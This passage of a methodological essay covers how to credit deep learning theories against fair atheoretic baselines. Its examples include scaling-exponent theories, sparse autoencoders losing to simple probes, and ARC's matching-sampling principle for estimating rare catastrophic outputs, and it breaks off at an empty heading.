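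The same arithmetic shows what is wrong with a theory that can fit anything. Suppose its core contains an adjustable constant that can produce any exponent from 0 to 1, all equally plausible before the measurement. The core then gave the interval a probability of 4 per cent, the same as the forecaster who knows nothing, so the ratio is 1. A theorist who sets the constant after seeing the measurement and reports a perfect fit is treating the probability as 100 per cent when it was 4 per cent.

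This calculation does not use dates, which supports Collins and Harker. But a date is often the only proof an outsider has that the theorist did not set the constant after the measurement. A prediction made in advance can also count against the theory. If the theorist had given her interval a probability of 80 per cent and the measurement had fallen outside it, the ratio would have been 0.20 / 0.96, or about 5 to 1 against the theory.

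### Explaining curiosities

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue against explaining deep learning's famous puzzles one at a time. Besides grokking, they discuss double descent. Statisticians used to expect that as a model grew, its error on new data would fall and then rise as the model began to memorize its training examples. In some experiments, the error then falls a second time. This effect depends on measuring a model's complexity by its number of weights, and it should disappear when engineers take the usual precautions against memorizing.

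Jeffares and van der Schaar offer a mock theory to show how easy it is to explain such a curve afterwards. They take published examples of double descent and grokking, round the trained weights to whole numbers, and count the primes. In both examples the count tracks the network's performance on new data. The mock theory is that training subtly favours prime-valued weights because of hidden arithmetic symmetries in the data. The observation is accurate, but nobody would expect an engineer to improve a network by controlling how many of its weights are prime.

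The likelihood ratio depends on how many quantities somebody could have counted. If there are a thousand, and each has a one in a hundred chance of following the curve by accident, about ten will follow it. Finding one of them was likely whether or not any theory about it is true, so the ratio is close to 1. Correctly predicting the error of another network from the same count would raise the ratio, provided that network played no part in choosing what to count.

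Jeffares and van der Schaar also point out that we already have a perfect explanation of everything a network does, since we can calculate its weights and outputs at every step. This explanation predicts exactly but teaches us almost nothing. Judging theories by their predictions still gives it no credit, because anyone can run the network. A forecaster without the theory gets the same answer, so the ratio is exactly 1.

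They also complain that narrow explanations are of little use even when they are correct. They would rather researchers use the curiosities to test broad theories, and give examples where this has worked. Double descent led researchers to reconsider the supposed trade-off between underfitting and memorizing. Work on grokking exposed a numerical instability in a standard network component, and researchers then developed a more stable alternative.

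### Can a theory predict a scaling exponent?

The complaint about usefulness doesn't apply to scaling exponents, because companies use them to plan expensive training runs. Simon and colleagues call the ability to calculate them from first principles "a decisive test" of any theory of scaling laws. In April 2026 they wrote that no framework could robustly do this across realistic settings, though they acknowledged recent progress by Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*.

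That theory describes how a language model's loss falls as the amount of training text grows, when nothing else limits the loss. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. The statistical link between the next token and an earlier one weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−β). A model trained on D tokens can detect a link only if it is stronger than the sampling noise, which shrinks as D^(−1/2). The model can therefore use tokens up to a distance proportional to D^(1/(2β)), where the link is as strong as the noise.

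The other ingredient is how much the extra context helps. As the usable context lengthens, the remaining uncertainty about the next token approaches its floor as n^(−γ). Substituting the usable distance for n gives

α = γ / (2β).

Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88 for TinyStories, a collection of simple computer-written stories. These values give a predicted α of 0.185 ± 0.013. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted α is 0.141 ± 0.025. The researchers then trained small language models on different amounts of text and measured the exponents directly. The measured range overlapped the predicted one for fits to as many as 10 of the first 12 points on TinyStories, and for fits to all 8 points on Wikipedia.

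Suppose a forecaster without the theory had spread belief evenly from 0.1 to 0.4. That forecaster would have given the ranges 0.172 to 0.198 and 0.116 to 0.166 probabilities of about 9 and 17 per cent, so two direct hits would give likelihood ratios of about 11 and 6 in the theory's favour. The real ratios are lower, because the ranges are only one standard error wide on each side and the measured exponents are uncertain too. The predictions are still respectable evidence for the theory, and better evidence than an explanation that could have produced any number.

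The prediction depends partly on trained networks. Nobody can count every long context in a body of text, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained models. But they estimated it from how one model's loss falls with the length of the context, and used it to predict how loss falls with the amount of training text. They also got consistent values of γ from models of quite different designs. They had more discretion with β on the Wikipedia articles, where the links weaken in two stages and they had to choose one. They chose the stage up to a distance of about 32 tokens, which the theory justifies because their models had too little data to use links beyond it.

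The theory deserves much less counterfactual credit. To estimate γ, the researchers needed a well-trained model at the largest amount of data they had, and anyone with that model and a few smaller ones could have measured α directly. The theory would be more useful to a laboratory if γ and β, measured with little compute, gave the right exponent for a far larger run. Nobody has shown this yet. The experiments reached contexts of a few tens of tokens, whereas leading models use more than 100,000.

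Liu and Gore (2026) propose a rival theory in *Neural Scaling Universality*. They argue that the exponent for training time is 1/3 whatever the text, and that the exponent for data is also about 1/3 because each training step normally uses fresh text. The 1/3 comes from softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. To give one option nearly all the probability, the network must spread its scores far apart. The loss falls as 1/b, where b is this spread, so its slope is proportional to 1/b². Training increases b at a rate proportional to that slope, so b³ grows in proportion to training time t. This means that b grows as t^(1/3) and the loss falls as t^(−1/3).

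This contradicts Simon and colleagues, who wrote that the observed exponents do not look like simple fractions. Liu and Gore fitted the exponent freely for four models of different sizes from Pythia, a family of public language models, and got values from 0.31 to 0.37. They also cite the 2022 Chinchilla study, which reported an exponent of 0.28 for data, and a later reanalysis that found 0.37. These results were public before the theory, but the derivation contains no constant that could have been adjusted to match them. However, when Liu and Gore fitted their full formula to the Chinchilla data, they left out models with too little training, which clearly did not follow the predicted law. The theory is about late training, so there is a reason to exclude them, but this is also the kind of freedom that Dellsén's objection is about.

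The difference between the theories matters in practice, because halving the part of the loss that more data can remove takes 8 times as much data if α is 1/3, but about 42 times as much if α is 0.185. Liu and Gore suggest that both theories may be right, with exponents depending on the text early in training and settling at 1/3 later. Lakatos would have asked whether this suggestion predicts anything or merely protects both theories. It could yield a prediction, because in Liu and Gore's later toy model the change should come roughly where the spread of the scores passes √(2 ln d), where d is the number of options. Someone could test this by taking two kinds of text for which Cagnetta and colleagues' formula gives different exponents, training past that point, and checking whether the exponents converge.

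Later work in 2026 has not overturned the April verdict. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, derived exact laws for a toy language model that predicts each token from the one before, but still described first-principles explanations as limited "even in simple settings". *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026), also from October, calls scaling laws largely empirical. Researchers also disagree about whether a network's design affects the exponent. Wang (2026), in *Coupled Scaling*, lists experiments in which it did and others in which a single exponent fitted several systems well. At least two theories now make numerical predictions, which is progress, but neither has predicted the exponent of a leading company's model before the company measured it.

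### When many old facts are enough

A theory that derives many known facts from a few assumptions deserves credit even if it predicts nothing new, as long as the facts outnumber the choices the theorist was free to make. A defender of learning mechanics could therefore argue that requiring new predictions is too strict.

Suppose a theory has two adjustable settings, each with ten possible values, and it reproduces six known facts, each of which could have turned out in ten equally likely ways. Without the theory, the probability of all six facts is one in a million. With it, one of the hundred combinations of settings gives the right facts, so the probability is one in a hundred, which is 10,000 times higher. In effect, the theorist uses two facts to choose the settings, and each of the other four contributes a factor of ten. If the theory had six such settings, the probability would be one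 in a million with or without it, so even a perfect fit would earn it no credit.

The theories that the theorist tried and abandoned also matter. If she had tried a thousand false theories of the same kind, the chance that at least one would pass by luck would be about 10 per cent, which is low enough for the match to remain good evidence. With only four facts in all, however, about ten of the thousand would pass. It also matters who chose the facts, because a list of six successes is much weaker evidence if the theorist left out twenty other facts on which the theory failed.

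The facts must also be independent of each other. Liu and Gore's theory explains five exponents: 1/3 for data and for model size, 1/6 for computing power, and 1 for both the width and the depth of the network. Only the exponents for data, width and depth are independent. The exponent for model size follows from those for width and depth when the builders choose the best shape for the network, and the exponent for computing power follows from those for data and model size. Liu and Gore explain each of the three independent exponents by a different mechanism, so their theory does not yet explain many facts from few assumptions.

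A second result now supports the softmax mechanism in particular. If this mechanism is what slows training, the spread of the scores should grow with an exponent of 1/3 somewhere inside the network while the loss falls. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, looked for this growth in the Pythia models. They found it in some of the attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens to use, but not in the final softmax, which produces the network's predictions and which earlier versions of the theory had modelled. Extending a fitted loss curve gives no reason to expect this pattern, so the match probably deserves more credit than another fit to the loss would. It would deserve still more if the theory had predicted which heads would show the growth.

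## What makes a comparison with an atheoretic baseline fair?

A prediction's value depends on how well other methods would have done, so a comparison that underestimates those methods overrates the theory. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, measured how often researchers underestimated the competing methods in a field that uses machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow, mainly in the hope of solving them faster. They found 82 articles that compared the speed of a machine-learning solver with that of a standard numerical method. In 76, the researchers claimed that the machine-learning solver was faster.

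McGreivy and Hakim checked these 76 claims against two rules. The first is to compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, because a standard solver also gets faster if its user accepts a less accurate answer. The second is to use a standard solver that is efficient for the equation. Although McGreivy and Hakim gave the articles the benefit of the doubt when unsure, 60 of the 76 (79 per cent) broke at least one rule.

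They then repeated the main results of ten articles, using stronger baselines, and the standard method did better in seven. One machine-learning solver had been reported as a thousand times faster than its baseline, but it was ten times slower than the stronger one. Another with the same reported advantage was only seven times faster. Most of the ten were highly cited articles about simple problems, so the rate may not hold for the whole field.

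Both theorists and people with less theoretical methods choose weak baselines. In this field the learned solvers were the less theoretical methods, and the neglected baselines came from decades of numerical mathematics. An unfair comparison can therefore give a theory too little credit as easily as too much.

Unfavourable comparisons also tend to go unreported. McGreivy and Hakim took a random sample of 60 articles about physics-informed neural networks, which specialists know to be slower than standard methods on these problems. Only 12 per cent reported the relative speed anywhere, and 8 per cent reported it in the abstract. Among the 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard method, 80 per cent reported this in the abstract. Anyone who judges a method by counting its published wins will therefore overrate it.

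### What to settle before seeing the data

McGreivy and Hakim suggest preregistration as one remedy, which means recording the prediction, the measurement, the baseline and the criterion of success before looking at the data. Suppose Ada wants to test her theory, which gives 0.3 as the best factor for the initial weights, against Ben's sweep on a new network. They need to agree on several things before either of them trains anything.

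If Ada predicts only that her factor "will help", almost any result will count in her favour. Ben could instead bias the test against her by holding her to more than the theory implies, for instance by using a narrow network when her derivation assumes a wide one.

They also have to choose one metric. A network can do well on final error, training speed or stability, and the more metrics Ada checks, the more likely one is to favour her factor by luck. Ben could exploit the same freedom by reporting a metric that the theory makes no predictions about.

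The fairest baseline is the sweep Ben would have run if he had never heard of Ada. A sweep that covers only factors from 1 to 10 is a weak baseline because it cannot find 0.3. But if Ben reads Ada's notebook and then sweeps only from 0.2 to 0.4, he is using her theory, and it deserves part of the credit for his success.

Unequal tuning can decide the comparison too. Ada might spend weeks adjusting the learning rate to suit her factor while Ben keeps the default. The bias can also run against her unintentionally. Engineers chose the default learning rate to suit the usual initial weights, so a new factor is at a disadvantage until somebody retunes the other settings.

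Tuning can also select a setting because it scored well by chance. Suppose twenty settings are equally good, but their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. On average, the highest-scoring one will look about 0.9 points better than it is. Ada and Ben should each retrain the network with their chosen settings and test it on photographs that neither of them has used.

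A matched budget gives both sides the same compute, data and tuning effort, but someone still has to choose its size. Suppose one random setting in twenty works as well as Ada's. The chance of finding at least one such setting is 40 per cent with ten random trials and 95 per cent with sixty. The theory looks better under the smaller budget, so its admirers and sceptics will disagree about which to use. Ada and Ben should use the budget that laboratories actually have for such decisions, or report results for several budgets.

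Finally, Ada and Ben need to decide how large a difference counts, over how many training runs, and what would count as a defeat. Otherwise Ada can call a half-point loss competitive, and Ben can dismiss a half-point win because it rests on only three runs.

Preregistration reveals changes to the plan, but a weak baseline is still weak if researchers chose it in advance. Preregistration also proves less in deep learning than in medicine, because a researcher can train a small network privately in an afternoon, see the result and then register a "prediction", like the dishonest scientist in Douglas and Magnus's example. It helps if another group runs the experiment, preferably on a network or data set that did not exist when the theorist registered the prediction. McGreivy and Hakim also recommend registered reports, where reviewers judge the plan and the journal promises to publish the outcome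 whatever it is, which gives researchers less reason to hide an unfavorable result.

### Skill and completeness

Once the test is over, the errors need a common scale. Skill compares the theory's error with that of a naive rule, such as always predicting the average:

skill = 1 − (theory's error / naive error).

Suppose the naive rule has an error of 0.40, the theory 0.25 and the best atheoretic method 0.20. The theory's skill is 1 − 0.25/0.40, or 37.5 per cent. Some of the remaining error may come from noise that no method could predict, so this score may be better than it looks.

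Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, deal with this by comparing the theory's improvement with the largest improvement anyone could achieve:

completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − best atheoretic error).

With the same three errors, completeness is 0.15/0.20, or 75 per cent. Completeness also equals the theory's skill divided by that of the best atheoretic method, whose skill here is 50 per cent.

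Fudenberg and colleagues' main example is cumulative prospect theory, according to which people distort probabilities when they decide how much a gamble is worth. The data consist of 8,906 valuations of 50 gambles by 179 students. The naive rule values each gamble at its average payout and has a squared error of 103.81, while prospect theory has an error of 67.38. They estimated the best achievable error with a lookup table, which predicts each gamble's valuation from its average valuation in other data. The table contains no psychology, and its error is 65.58. Prospect theory's skill is only 35 per cent, but its completeness is 95 per cent, so a better theory could hardly improve the predictions without more information about the gambles or the students.

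Both measures depend on the naive rule. If the naive error in the first example were 0.80 instead of 0.40, the theory's skill would rise to 69 per cent and its completeness to 92 per cent, although its predictions would be the same. Completeness also depends on which cases the researcher tests. Fudenberg and colleagues found that a model of how people play unfamiliar games was 68 per cent complete on one large set of games, but 97 per cent complete on games where one move was much better than the others against a random opponent.

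Completeness is harder to measure in deep learning, because nobody can train a large network thousands of times to fill in a lookup table. The best atheoretic error is therefore only the lowest anyone has found so far. If a less thorough search finds an error of 0.24 instead of 0.20, the theory's completeness rises from 75 to 94 per cent. A theory that beats every atheoretic method tried would score above 100 per cent, which may mean that the theory is very good or that too few methods were tried.

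A theory with high completeness may still deserve little counterfactual credit. In the example with errors of 0.25 and 0.20, the atheoretic method is more accurate, so anybody who could run it wouldn't need the theory's predictions. Completeness is better suited to judging evidential credit, because it measures how much of the predictable pattern the theory captures. But a high score is weaker evidence for the theory if it could have captured any other pattern just as well.

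### Could the theory have fitted anything?

Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, measure this possibility with "restrictiveness." They generate many random data sets that meet a few basic conditions, such as that people prefer more money to less. They fit the theory to each one and divide its remaining error by the naive rule's error. Restrictiveness is the average of these ratios. A theory that fits every generated data set perfectly scores 0, and one that never improves on the naive rule scores 1.

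A good theory is both complete and restrictive, since it fits the real data but would have failed on most others. Fudenberg and colleagues compared several versions of prospect theory on the gambles in which people could only gain money:

| Adjustable numbers in the theory | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 95% | 0.29 |
| Two, both for how people distort probabilities | 91% | 0.49 |
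| One, for how people value amounts of money | 18% | 0.81 |

The version of the theory with three adjustable numbers removes 95 per cent of the removable error on real data and 71 per cent on invented data, so much of its success comes from flexibility. Fudenberg and colleagues prefer a version with two adjustable numbers, because dropping one lowers the share removed on real data by only four points and makes the theory far more restrictive.

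The table also shows a weakness in judging flexibility by the number of adjustable numbers, as Akaike's score does. With only three adjustable numbers for 25 gambles, a model can mimic most of the patterns that the basic conditions allow.

Restrictiveness also depends on how researchers choose to invent the data sets. When Fudenberg and colleagues made small changes to the random process that generates them, the score of 0.29 moved between 0.17 and 0.41. Researchers should therefore choose the process before they calculate the score. A scaling theory with a constant that can produce any exponent from 0 to 1 would score close to 0 if the invented exponents all lay in that range. The critical curvature of 2/η would score much higher, because the calculation leaves nothing to adjust.

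Economists are still working on how to combine the two measures. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) suggests an inherent trade-off between them, and attributes the high completeness of machine-learning algorithms to their flexibility. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a version of completeness that scores all the predictions a theory allows, weighted by their probability, not only the best-fitting one. A theory with many badly fitting settings then gets a lower score, just as the likelihood ratio penalized the theorist who set her constant after seeing the measurement.

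### How much data is a theory worth?

Neither measure shows how much work a theory saves. The equivalent sample size is more useful for that. Gao, Han and Liang (2026) define it in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* as the smallest amount of data that an ordinary learning algorithm needs to predict as well as a given predictor. They find it by training the algorithm on larger and larger samples until its average error is no higher than the predictor's.

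Gao and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4 descriptions of people from a large American household survey and asked it to predict facts about them. At 95 per cent confidence, an algorithm needed at least 590 or 676 survey responses to match GPT-4 on home ownership, depending on the algorithm. The corresponding lower bounds were 41 and 59 for drinking, and 17 and 20 for hourly wages. For smoking, they could not rule out that a single response was enough.

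The method works for any fixed prediction rule, so a theory can take the language model's place. In deep learning, the unit of data would often be a training run. Suppose a theory forecasts the loss of a large network with an average error of 0.02. A curve fitted to four small runs has an average error of 0.05, which falls to 0.03 with six runs and 0.02 with nine. So the theory is worth nine small runs. If each run costs $20,000, the forecast replaces $180,000 of experiments, and that figure is easy to convert into counterfactual credit.

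But many theories need data of their own. If the theorist used three runs to measure the theory's constants, the theory saves only six runs, or $120,000. In 2007, Ido Erev and colleagues applied a similar measure to theories of games, and these theories also had constants to estimate. They calculated how many observations of people's behaviour a simple average needed to predict as well as each theory.

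The choice of learning algorithm matters as much as the choice of any other baseline. If the algorithm can fit only straight lines and the true relationship is a curve, it may never match the theory, however much data it gets. The equivalent sample size is then infinite, mostly because of the algorithm's limits. Gao and colleagues therefore recommend algorithms that suit the problem and are hard to beat.

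### A method that lost to simple baselines

Sparse autoencoders are a good case for these standards, because researchers put great effort into them before testing them widely against simple alternatives. They are a tool for interpreting language models, inspired by the superposition hypothesis. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The hypothesis is that the model represents more concepts than there are numbers in the list by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

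In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether these features help with probing, which is training a simple classifier to detect something from a model's activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They expected the features to help most in difficult conditions, with few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data.

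In their main test, Kantamneni and colleagues simulated an engineer choosing a classifier. The engineer tries five ordinary kinds, with ten settings for each, picks the best on one part of the data and measures its accuracy on another. The researchers then added classifiers based on sparse autoencoders to the options and repeated the process. With plenty of balanced data, the engineer chose one of the added classifiers for 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance fell slightly. With few examples or unequal classes, adding them made no meaningful difference on average. The engineer cannot choose reliably when the labels are wrong or the test data differ from the rest, so the researchers compared the methods directly in those cases, and the autoencoder classifiers again did no better.

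This design is fairer than simply comparing two methods, because it measures what the new tool adds to the old ones. It also prevents the mistake of training classifiers on dozens of autoencoders and reporting whichever did best on the final test, which could make autoencoders look better than the baselines by luck.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering. Steering means changing a model's activations so that its answers include a chosen concept. A language model gave the answers a combined score from 0 to 2 for whether they included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894, while steering with sparse autoencoders scored 0.165. Even a very simple steering method did better than the autoencoders, scoring 0.239. It pushes the model's activations along the difference between their averages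 for texts with and without the concept.

On detection, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the same difference of averages scored 0.942. Sparse autoencoders scored 0.695 when Wu and colleagues chose each feature by its existing label. But the difference of averages used labelled examples. When Wu and colleagues used the same examples to choose the autoencoders' features, their score rose to 0.917. This closed about 90 per cent of the gap, so most of the gap on detection came from unequal information. Choosing features this way did not help with steering, where the autoencoders' score fell slightly to 0.157.

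Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that better labels would help with steering too. They matched features to tags, such as "baseball", that people put on online forum posts, and kept only the best matches. Steering with these features came close to the score that Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, a way of retraining a model that takes little compute, but still scored below prompting.

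This is a real improvement, but the comparison with LoRA is not fair. The LoRA score comes from the original concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen used concepts selected by their own procedure. Prompting also did better on the new concepts, which suggests that they were easier. Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned more, trying 20 steering strengths on 20 instructions for each feature, compared with 14 strengths on 10 instructions in AxBench.

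Jørgensen and Hansen also say that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, since developers train language models to follow instructions. Whether it is unfair depends on the kind of credit. Someone who wants a model to talk about baseball can ask it to, so prompting is the right baseline for counterfactual credit. But it is a poor baseline for testing whether concepts correspond to directions in a model's activations, because prompting can work well whether or not they do.

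Another kind of baseline removes the part of a method that is supposed to produce its results. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders in which some components stayed at or near their random starting values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing what a model does. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the concepts a model uses.

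Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations by adding together a few directions from a list of 3,200, so the superposition hypothesis was true of them. When some directions were much rarer than others, three of the four types of autoencoder found only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, and the fourth found 43 per cent. If the method can fail this badly where the hypothesis holds, its failures on real language models are not much evidence against the hypothesis. We can no longer credit the theory with leading to a useful tool, but it may still be true.

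A fair comparison tests a new method against both its predecessors and the simple baseline, because a method can easily improve on its predecessors without matching the baseline. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) describes an autoencoder design that beat the available autoencoders on a standard set of tests but gained only marginally on the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues.

Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that the negative results come from the wrong kind of task. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, point out that in probing and steering, the researcher names the concept beforehand. They think autoencoders are most useful when nobody knows which concept to look for, such as when a researcher wants to know what makes people click on a headline. An autoencoder supplies a long list of candidate concepts, whereas a probe can only test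 one that somebody has already suggested.

This distinction is reasonable, and it amounts to claiming credit for guidance. But discovery needs baselines as well. Kantamneni and colleagues tried using autoencoders to find misleading patterns and errors in data sets, which is close to the use that Peng and colleagues recommend. The results looked promising until better baselines did about as well without autoencoders. For the headlines, an obvious baseline would be to show a language model the same data and ask it for hypotheses. Under a matched budget, both methods would propose the same number of concepts, and we would test which list better predicted clicks on new headlines.

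### Forecasters as a baseline

When no rival method produces a number to compare with the theory's, the baseline can be a forecast of the study's result, made beforehand by experts or a language model. Such forecasts also supply the denominator of the likelihood ratio for counterfactual credit.

Suppose Ada predicts that a scaling exponent will fall within a certain interval. Before the measurement, thirty engineers each divide 100 points among the possible values. The average share they give her interval is the baseline, which is the denominator in the comparison. Collecting the forecasts in advance keeps hindsight from influencing them.

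The engineers must not know Ada's theory, or their forecasts will include its contribution. They also need a reason to try, since thirty people who answer in ten seconds are a weak baseline. They should have whatever evidence they would normally have, including any small training runs. The rule for combining their answers has to be part of the plan, because if a sceptic waits for the result and then picks the most accurate of the thirty, that engineer may have been right by luck.

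Language models are cheaper to ask than human experts, and their training data have a known end date. Gao and colleagues reduced the risk that GPT-4 had already seen the answers by using survey data released in October 2024, after the model's training data ended in April 2023. To test a theory, the training data should end before the theory itself became public, not just before the result did, because otherwise the model's forecasts could draw on the theory. For an old theory, the only models that meet this cutoff may be too weak to be a serious baseline, and human experts will already know the theory.

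It is also hard to know how far to trust a language model's forecast. In Gao and colleagues' study, the same model was as informative as hundreds of survey responses on one question, and perhaps only a single response on another question about the same people. The study tested predictions about human behaviour, so it doesn't show how well a model would forecast the results of training a neural network. Before using a model as a baseline, researchers should test it on similar experiments whose results could not have been in its training data. Otherwise a theory may get credit for beating a model that is poor at forecasting such experiments.

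## What happened when a theory programme named its baseline in advance?

A theory programme can settle part of this argument beforehand by naming the method it has to beat. *Competing with sampling*, a 2025 post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), named random sampling. ARC is a nonprofit that does mathematical research on AI alignment. It wants to predict a network's average behaviour from its weights, at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs would with the same amount of computation. When ARC published this goal, it already had an experiment in which its method matched sampling on untrained networks, so the post did not preregister that result. But it set the standard before the full proofs, the published measurements and a public contest.

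ARC's interest in averages comes from safety. A program could read a model's answer and output 1 if the answer is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The program's average output over all the inputs the model might receive is the probability of a catastrophe. If engineers could estimate this probability with little compute, they could train the model to reduce it.

Sampling is the natural baseline because anyone who can run the network can do it, without understanding anything about how the network works. One runs the network on N random inputs and averages the results, with

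expected squared error = variance of the output / N.

Sampling works poorly for rare events. If a catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion, a million samples almost certainly won't include one, so the estimate will be zero.

ARC gives an example of what understanding could add. Suppose an answer is catastrophic only if three things are true of it, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows from the network's structure that the three are independent can estimate each probability separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling alone would need about 10¹⁸ runs to produce one such answer.

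### The matching sampling principle

ARC calls its standard the matching sampling principle. An estimator receives the network's weights, an explanation of the network's structure and a tolerance ε. The explanation may be about as long as the list of weights, and people need not be able to understand it. The principle holds that every network design has an estimator, and every setting of the weights has an explanation, such that for every ε

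runtime ≤ constant × (1/ε²) × time to run the network once

(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance of the output

and the estimator is "mechanistic". Both limits describe sampling with 1/ε² inputs. If ε is 0.01, the estimator may take about as long as 10,000 runs of the network, and its squared error may be at most a ten-thousandth of the variance.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic estimator deduces a network's average output from its structure, whereas sampling infers it from examples. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, and the explanation of its structure suggests only that its average output is 0. If a hundred inputs are tried and all give 1, sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would have to give 0.0001, counting the untested inputs as 0, because nothing in the explanation implies that they resemble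 the hundred tested.

This answer looks perverse, and it is badly wrong if the network always outputs 1. ARC replies that the constant output must then have a short explanation, and that the estimator would get the answer right if it had that explanation. The principle is therefore a substantial claim that any pattern sampling can detect in a network has a structural reason short enough to write down.

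This first version had a loophole. The explanation could state the average and the estimator could copy it, which would meet both numerical conditions without any understanding of the network.

ARC closed the loophole by splitting the input into a context c and a remainder x. The estimator must now give the average over x for a context that somebody picks at random, and the error condition becomes

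average over c of (estimate − true average for c)² ≤ ε² × average over c of the variance.

A 100-bit context has more than 10³⁰ possible values, so an explanation no longer than the weights can't list an answer for each. It has to describe something the estimator can use to work out the answers.

The repaired principle is still only a claim that a good explanation exists, which doesn't help if nobody can find it. ARC therefore also proposes a stronger version, in which a second program monitors the network during training and builds the explanation in about the time the training takes.

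The principle requires an estimator only to match sampling because some networks have little structure to exploit. ARC expects an estimator that matches sampling on every network to beat it easily on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. Nobody has proved this, and the programme's practical value depends on it.

### Carrying a distribution through a network

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) tried to meet ARC's standard on untrained networks. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) of width n passes a list of n numbers through several layers. Each layer multiplies the list by a matrix of weights, then applies a simple activation function to every number, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights are random but are given to the algorithm, which has to estimate that particular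 network's average output over normally distributed inputs.

Their method, cumulant propagation, never runs an input through the network. Instead it carries a summary of the distribution from layer to layer. The summary consists of cumulants, which are statistics of increasing order. First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher orders measure how far a distribution departs from a normal one, for which they are all zero. The version that stops at second order works as follows:

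1. Start with the inputs, which have means of 0, variances of 1 and covariances of 0.
2. Multiply by the weight matrix W. Means μ become Wμ, and the covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
3. Apply ReLU, treating the numbers as normally distributed. A number with mean 0 and variance 1 then gets a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. A small covariance between two such numbers shrinks to about a quarter.
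4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every hidden layer, multiply by the last weight matrix, and report the means.

The approximation comes in at step 3, because numbers are no longer normally distributed after ReLU. But the next layer adds up many of them, and a sum of many weakly related numbers is nearly normal. The error shrinks as the network gets wider. If the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order K, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K, though each extra order takes more computing.

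### The results on random networks

For networks of width n with a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm reaches a squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε², while sampling takes time of order n²/ε². At a width of 1,000, the algorithm would need about a thousandth of the computation, apart from a constant factor. They proved this advantage only for high accuracy, where ε² is at most of order 1/n². For rougher estimates, they proved only that the algorithm matches sampling. The proofs also assume that the activation function is a polynomial, which ReLU isn't.

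The experiments used ReLU anyway. On networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, the algorithms beat sampling at budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. With two hidden layers, they beat it by a factor of around 1,000. With eight, the fourth-order version did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the algorithms' squared error grows as (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, whereas sampling's error doesn't grow with depth.

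Wu and colleagues also tried a stronger baseline, quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the inputs more evenly than chance would. It improved on plain sampling by a factor of 1 to 10, much less than the new algorithms did on the shallower networks. However, the comparison favours the new algorithms in one way, because it matches budgets by arithmetic operations rather than running time. The new algorithms spent most of their running time on operations that add little to that count. Wu and colleagues expect better code to fix this, but until then the saving in time is smaller than the saving in arithmetic.

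The theory deserves counterfactual credit here because the error analysis shaped the algorithm. It showed that the usual approximation works for the covariance of two different neurons, which is small in a wide network, but not for a neuron's own variance. Wu and colleagues therefore handle the variances separately and make similar corrections at higher orders. When they removed the corrections, the error stopped shrinking with width and the method no longer performed as well as sampling, as the analysis had predicted.

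This experiment can't show that only theory would have led to the corrections. Researchers were already calculating means and variances through networks in 1999, and a programmer might have found the second-order correction by chance. The general rule for every order would probably have been much harder to find by trial and error.

The algorithm also did well on rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last activation function so that it output 1 only when its input exceeded 3, and gave the algorithm about as much computing as 5,695 samples would take. With that budget, sampling does worse than guessing a probability of zero once an event is rarer than one in 5,695. The algorithm's relative error stayed below 30 per cent for events as rare as one in 570,000, and it outperformed every baseline until the probability was close to one in 57 million.

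### An open contest

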